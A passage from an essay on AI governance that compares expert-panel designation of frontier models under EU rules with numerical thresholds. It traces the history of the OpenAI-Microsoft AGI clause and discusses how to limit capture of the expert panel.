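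A developer can't calculate in advance whether the panel will issue an alert. But a model below the compute threshold is designated by a formal decision, so the developer at least learns its obligations at that point. This is fairer than SB 1047's benchmark clause, which would have left developers to guess whether it covered them. The decision may come only after release, though, when it is too late to require safeguards during training.

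### The OpenAI and Microsoft clause

A contract between OpenAI and Microsoft also came to rely on an expert panel. For several years, Microsoft would have lost commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI achieved AGI. Their 2019 agreement defined AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work, according to techyes.pages.dev's *Microsoft and OpenAI's definition of AGI was just revealed*. Like the EU's definition of a general-purpose model, this definition refers to a broad range of work but includes no list of tasks and no test.

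OpenAI and Microsoft later added a criterion that was easier to measure. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) cites a report that, under a 2023 agreement, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate about $100 billion in profits for its earliest investors. But profit is a poor guide to generality. A narrow system that found profitable drugs might meet the criterion, while a highly general one that OpenAI gave away would have trouble meeting it.

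Until October 2025, OpenAI alone could decide that it had achieved AGI, according to Fortune (2025). A new agreement that month required an independent panel to verify any such declaration. Under the agreement, OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. Its rights to OpenAI's models and products would last through 2032 whatever the panel decided, and would include models developed after AGI.

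The agreement also included a compute threshold. If Microsoft used OpenAI's technology to develop AGI before any declaration, its models would be subject to compute limits well above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. The companies chose a measurable limit for this part of the agreement even though a panel was available.

Both companies had a financial interest in the panel's answer, because a finding of AGI would have ended OpenAI's revenue-sharing obligation and some of Microsoft's rights. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft call AGI pointless, then make it the linchpin* notes that the companies published no criteria for the decision and did not name the panel's members. Confidential criteria may be acceptable in a contract between two large companies, but a law's criteria need to be public because developers who had no part in writing them must obey them.

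The arrangement lasted about six months. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for verifying it were unchanged. On April 27 they announced an amended agreement under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030, subject to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a license to models and products through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. The announcement doesn't mention AGI, but Willison and The Verge both concluded from the new wording that the clause had ended. They are very likely right, since the payments and the license now depend on dates.

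Microsoft said the new agreement provided "greater predictability". Two companies dividing revenue can make their agreement predictable by choosing a date, which doesn't have to match when a model gains any particular ability. A safety law can't rely on a date this way, because a model may become dangerous earlier or later than expected. The contract is therefore better evidence that uncertainty is a problem than that expert judgment is useless.

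### Limiting capture

Relying on expert judgment gives companies a small group of people to try to influence. The EU requires its panel members to have no conflicts of interest with AI companies, publish declarations of interests and take no outside instructions. These rules reduce the risk but also exclude some of the people who know the leading models best. National interests can also affect the panel, since at least 80% of the experts must come from the EU and a few associated European countries, and some governments want lighter duties for their own companies. A limit of three experts per country prevents any one country from dominating the panel.

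Numerical thresholds don't remove this risk. Johnson found that the US government relaxed its supercomputer controls based on manufacturers' predictions about their next mass-produced processors instead of actual sales. Developers would have similar influence over a benchmark threshold if the regulator relied on their forecasts to decide when to raise it.

Experts are easier to hold to account if they explain their decisions. If the EU published the reasons for each designation, along with the non-confidential test results, later developers could compare their own models with earlier cases. The first few developers would still face much uncertainty. After a dozen decisions, a developer might have a fairly good idea of which models the panel and the Commission would designate, and a company that got unusually lenient treatment would be easier to spot.
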